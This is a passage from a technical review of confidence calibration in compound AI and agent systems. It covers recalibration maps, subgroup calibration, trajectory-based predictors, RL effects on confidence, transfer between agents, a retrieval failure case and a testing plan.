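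This guarantee holds only on average and only for questions like the labelled ones. The map also doesn't show which stage to repair. Calibrated components are still useful inside the system, for example when a router compares a score with a threshold, but the final confidence needs its own check. In the panels of communicating agents, simple maps fitted on final outcomes removed more than half of the vote share's calibration error.

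A recalibration map whose only input is the reader's constant 95% can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the age of the source document as a second input might. Suppose a quarter of answers come from older documents and 40% of those are right, compared with 88% of the rest. Reporting 40% and 88%, instead of 76% for every answer, lowers the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.139. This uses the same 500 labels as before.

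### Calibration within subgroups

Suppose a system answers some questions directly, searches an archive for the others, and always reports 80% confidence. Direct answers are right 90% of the time and searched answers 60%. With twice as many direct answers as searched ones, overall accuracy is 80% and ECE is zero. If the proportions then reverse, accuracy falls to 70% and the system is overconfident by 10 points, although each route is as accurate as before. If the system had reported 90% for direct answers and 60% for searched ones, it would have stayed calibrated with any mix of the two.

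Calibration within subgroups requires

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p, g) = p

for every group g as well as every confidence p. A live system can use only groups it can identify when it reports its confidence, such as the route, the number of steps so far or the age of the documents.

Fitting one map to all the data does not ensure calibration at every step. After Lin and colleagues recalibrated an agent's forecasts on pooled checkpoints, the worst error among step numbers with at least 30 checkpoints fell only from 0.289 to 0.260, still more than nine times the pooled error. Simulated forecasts that were calibrated at every step produced a ratio that large in only about 1 in 1,000 draws, so small samples can't explain it.

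Each group of answers with its own recalibration map needs its own labels. If a group's accuracy is near 76%, 70 labelled answers are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, and 280 to within 5. Most developers can therefore label enough answers for a few broad groups, but not for every combination of route, length and topic.

### Beliefs held by a controller

Final outcomes can also determine how a system combines evidence from its components. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agent systems should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In their proposal, a controller (the software that chooses which model or tool to call next) keeps one probability that the task will succeed and treats each component's message as evidence about whether it will. The language models themselves don't need to have coherent probabilities. In the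 paper's coding example, success means that the program passes all its tests.

From past tasks, the developer estimates q, the chance of success after a particular kind of message, such as a reviewer's approval. The controller then calculates

new odds = old odds × (odds of q / odds of the base rate)^α.

The exponent α discounts messages that are unreliable or that repeat earlier evidence. Suppose 60% of programs pass, and each of two reviewers has had an 80% pass rate among the programs they approved. If both approve a program, α = 1 gives it a 91% chance of passing, which is right if the reviewers' errors are independent. Setting α to 0.5 gives 80%, which is right if the reviewers always agree.

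This approach calibrates each component's message against the final event, but the combined probability still depends on the component weights, α. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest one formula that sets each weight from the component's past log score. It doesn't account for accurate reviewers who make the same mistakes. It also sums past losses instead of averaging them, so a component that the controller consults more often gets a lower weight than an equally accurate one. Tuning the weights together on held-out tasks, in line with another of their suggestions, would avoid both problems. They illustrate the proposal with worked examples but don't test it experimentally, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence that simpler, prompt-based coordination suffers from the lack of explicit probabilities.

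In practice, most agent software discards the information such a controller would need. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains that standard interfaces pass on a search query, a passage or an answer without the uncertainty behind it. If a retriever is almost equally confident in two versions of the fund's rules, it sends the reader the same passage as it would if it were certain.

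Some agent systems do pass on their uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes debates in which agents attach confidence to their messages, and decentralized systems in which agents exchange beliefs and update them by fixed rules. But the numbers they exchange may be badly calibrated, so *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) distinguishes a probability that an agent states from one recalibrated for another agent to use.

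### Fitting a model to the whole run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) is a trained predictor that estimates success from an agent's entire run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start with the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote and calculate 48 features of four kinds:

- changes in confidence from one step to the next
- the stability of confidence within a step
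- confidence at the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic regression turns these features into a probability. With only a few hundred labelled runs and 48 features, ordinary regression could easily fit noise, so the researchers add a penalty on large weights. One version keeps all the features, and another sets many weights to zero.

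They tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with 165 to 500 tasks each. These covered factual questions, mathematics, science and GAIA's web and file tasks. An automatic judge marked the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. The table shows three of the benchmarks, with the science questions in GPQA asked without answer options:

| Confidence | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam ECE | Humanity's Last Exam AUROC |
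|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Tokens, whole run | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Tokens, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, fewer features | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The large improvement in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence for the value of the 48 features. The Brier scores imply that the agent solved only about 10% of those questions. Temperature scaling couldn't lower confidence to that level, but Platt scaling of a single score could. A constant forecast of 10% would also match HTC's Brier score of 0.090.

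The gains in AUROC are better evidence that the features help. Compared with the best simpler signal, HTC's AUROC was about 0.05 higher on SimpleQA, 0.06 on GPQA and 0.02 on Humanity's Last Exam. No single kind of feature did as well as a combination, though the most informative kind was usually confidence at the start or end of the run. Because it uses confidence at the end of the run, HTC as tested scores runs after they finish, and it requires a model whose developer provides token probabilities.

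The model's simplicity seems to suit small data sets. With 100 to 400 labelled runs from SimpleQA, HTC had lower and steadier errors than five alternatives, including neural networks that take the raw sequence of probabilities as input.

### Transfer to new tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The figures in parentheses are for a model trained on the target benchmark itself:

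| Trained on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 (0.055) | 0.681 (0.665) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.081 (0.048) | 0.792 (0.816) |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 (0.055) | 0.689 (0.665) |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |

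The last row shows that discrimination can transfer even when calibration doesn't. The model trained on MMLU-Pro ranked the runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a model trained on that benchmark, but its probabilities were about 50 percentage points too high. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to different patterns of reasoning. The difference in success rates is a simpler explanation, since a model fitted where the agent usually succeeds will predict too much success where it usually fails. Refitting only the intercept on a small labelled sample would probably correct most of this error. It would help less on GPQA, where the model trained on SimpleQA also ranked runs less well.

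A model trained on seven benchmarks together had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, compared with 0.142 for a model trained on GAIA. Zhang and colleagues describe the pooled model as a step towards a general calibrator for agents. But with only 165 tasks, even perfectly calibrated forecasts could have an ECE of about 0.1. The pooled model also had a lower AUROC than the GAIA-trained model (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

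### Training for correctness raises confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence differently. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a problem and software rewards the correct ones. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way with its reasoning mode switched off. Its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

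A reward for correctness doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain. If the model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time, moving all the probability to that answer raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1. The model may then be just as certain of its wrong answers to new problems.

Overall calibration still improved, because accuracy rose too. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of token confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248. A separate measure restricted to overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the printed formula, this measure is part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the software must have calculated it differently, perhaps as an average over the overconfident answers alone. Discrimination clearly got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749 for token confidence and from 0.609 to 0.532,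 close to chance, for stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. In an overconfident model, the changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their proof does not account for how higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. However, adding a Brier reward to the reward for correctness did reduce accuracy in their experiments, giving an ECE of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy.

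Their remedy separates the two goals. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for a right answer affects only the tokens before the marker, and the reward for well-calibrated confidence affects only those after it. This gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

The confidence reward is the negative absolute distance between the reported confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in the same group of samples. This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, 70% of the answers to a question are right, and the model can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Its best report is then 0.85, because the most likely target is halfway between 0.7 and 1. At 30%, the best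 report is 0.15. Squaring the distance would make the true probability the best report in both cases.

### Rewarding forecasts of the final outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends these rewards from single answers to runs with many steps. At each step, the agent gives an action and an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed. When the run ends, its outcome becomes the label for every forecast, and each forecast earns a reward based on the Brier score. The training method already runs several attempts at each task, so the labels require no extra work.

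Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on household chores in ALFWorld with four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the success rate stayed near 20%. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Because failed runs are longer, only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

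An extra term in two of the rewards probably caused much of the remaining error. To keep the agent from always forecasting 0 or 100%, Hathidara added 0.4c(1 − c) to the reward for a forecast c. If the true chance is p, the forecast with the highest expected reward is then (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of p. With an average p of 5.7%, these forecasts average 18%. The two versions with this term had an ECE of about 0.115, compared with 0.054 for the two that rewarded spread around the group's average.

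Discrimination also improved, at least early in a run. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs after training, compared with 49% before.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared forecasts between tasks and between attempts at the same task. The AUROC between tasks rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, depending on the version of the reward, though the gain was statistically significant for only one version. No version significantly improved the AUROC within tasks. The agent therefore mainly became better at identifying hard tasks, rather than failing attempts at a given task. It could also identify hard tasks sooner. Before training, its most likely forecast at the first step was exactly 50% for each of 64 test tasks. After training, first-step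 forecasts had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.700.

Such forecasts can help a developer decide which tasks to give to an agent. They are less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again, which requires telling bad attempts at the same task from good ones. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training improved forecasts within tasks during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

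### New agents and new task mixes

A confidence map can become wrong when the agent, one of its components or the mix of tasks changes. If only the success rate has changed, and successful and failed runs otherwise look the same as before, the developer can correct each forecast by multiplying its odds by the new odds of success divided by the old odds. If the success rate falls from 60% to 30%, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 53%. The developer needs an estimate of the new success rate but doesn't need a new map.

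In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested how well confidence transfers between agents. The audit used 4,989 runs by ten models on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A separate predictor, trained on nine models' runs, forecast the outcomes of the tenth model's runs and stopped a run once its confidence in either success or failure reached 95%.

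When the predictor forecast success, its confidence was on average only 1.9 points too high across all ten models. But for GPT-5 mini, its confidence was about 97%, while only 78% of the 235 runs succeeded. Correcting for GPT-5 mini's actual success rate reduced this gap from 19 to 14 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, confidence in forecasts of failure was 11 points too high, and the correction hardly changed this.

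Cao found no evidence that transfer fails broadly. When one predictor scored two new models, their corrected gaps typically differed by 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure, below the 5-point threshold set in advance. The errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted when the training models, tasks and stopping thresholds changed. But Cao had chosen these two from 20 combinations of model and forecast because their errors looked large and consistent, and the further tests reused the same runs, so the true errors may be somewhat smaller.

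Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not confirm either error. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor's confidence never rose high enough to forecast success. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from 11 points too low to 26 too high. There was too little data to contradict the first result. Cao recommends checking calibration on each new agent before using a predictor to stop its runs.

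Replacing an agent with a smaller model trained to imitate it could cause a similar problem. Lin and colleagues expect a predictor fitted to the larger model's runs to be too optimistic about situations the smaller model can't handle. They found no study that measures the effect.

### A failure between components

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a document system whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 combines how much of the correct content the output contains with how much of the output is correct. Nobody noticed the drop for 11 days, and every component passed its health checks throughout.

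Rebuilding the search index changed how the system scaled document embeddings, which shifted the similarity scores. The retriever began sending the generator many irrelevant documents, and the generator wrote confident but wrong answers. The dashboards didn't show the problem because they measured response times and error rates, which don't change when the retriever runs normally but returns irrelevant documents.

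A small end-to-end test would have detected a drop of this size. If the scores had been shares of right answers, the developers could expect 41 right answers out of 50 before the rebuild and about 30 after it, a difference of about four standard deviations. A confidence map fitted before the rebuild would still have given about 82%.

The incident comes from workshop slides that review 150 production failures and report large benefits from checking the data passed between components. The slides don't include enough detail to judge those measurements, but the incident alone is a good reason to test final answers as well as components.

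### A test plan

A developer can test and maintain a system's confidence as follows:

1. Define a right final answer and label a random sample of real tasks by that definition. Keep all runs of a task together, and use some tasks to fit the map and others to test it. If the map will serve new agents, leave out whole agents as well.
2. Record the system confidence exactly as the user would see it, after all retries, votes and checks. Report the signed gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and compare them with a constant forecast and, for agents, with a step counter.
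3. Repeat the comparison for each route and for short and long runs. During a run, group forecasts by the number of steps so far. Give the number of tasks in each group, and merge groups that are too small instead of leaving them out.
4. After any change to a model, prompt, index, verifier, threshold or retry limit, run the whole system again on a fixed set of questions with known answers. About 50 questions can reveal a large failure like the one after the index rebuild. Detecting a 5-point change takes several hundred.
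5. Label a fresh sample of live tasks at regular intervals. A fixed set of questions can't show that users have started to ask harder ones, or that the right answers have changed.

If all the forecasts are too high by a similar amount but still rank the answers well, refitting the intercept may be enough. If the errors differ between routes, or AUROC has fallen, the developer should refit the full map or look for a fault in the system. The developer can use the tasks that revealed the problem to help fit the new map, but must test it on different tasks.
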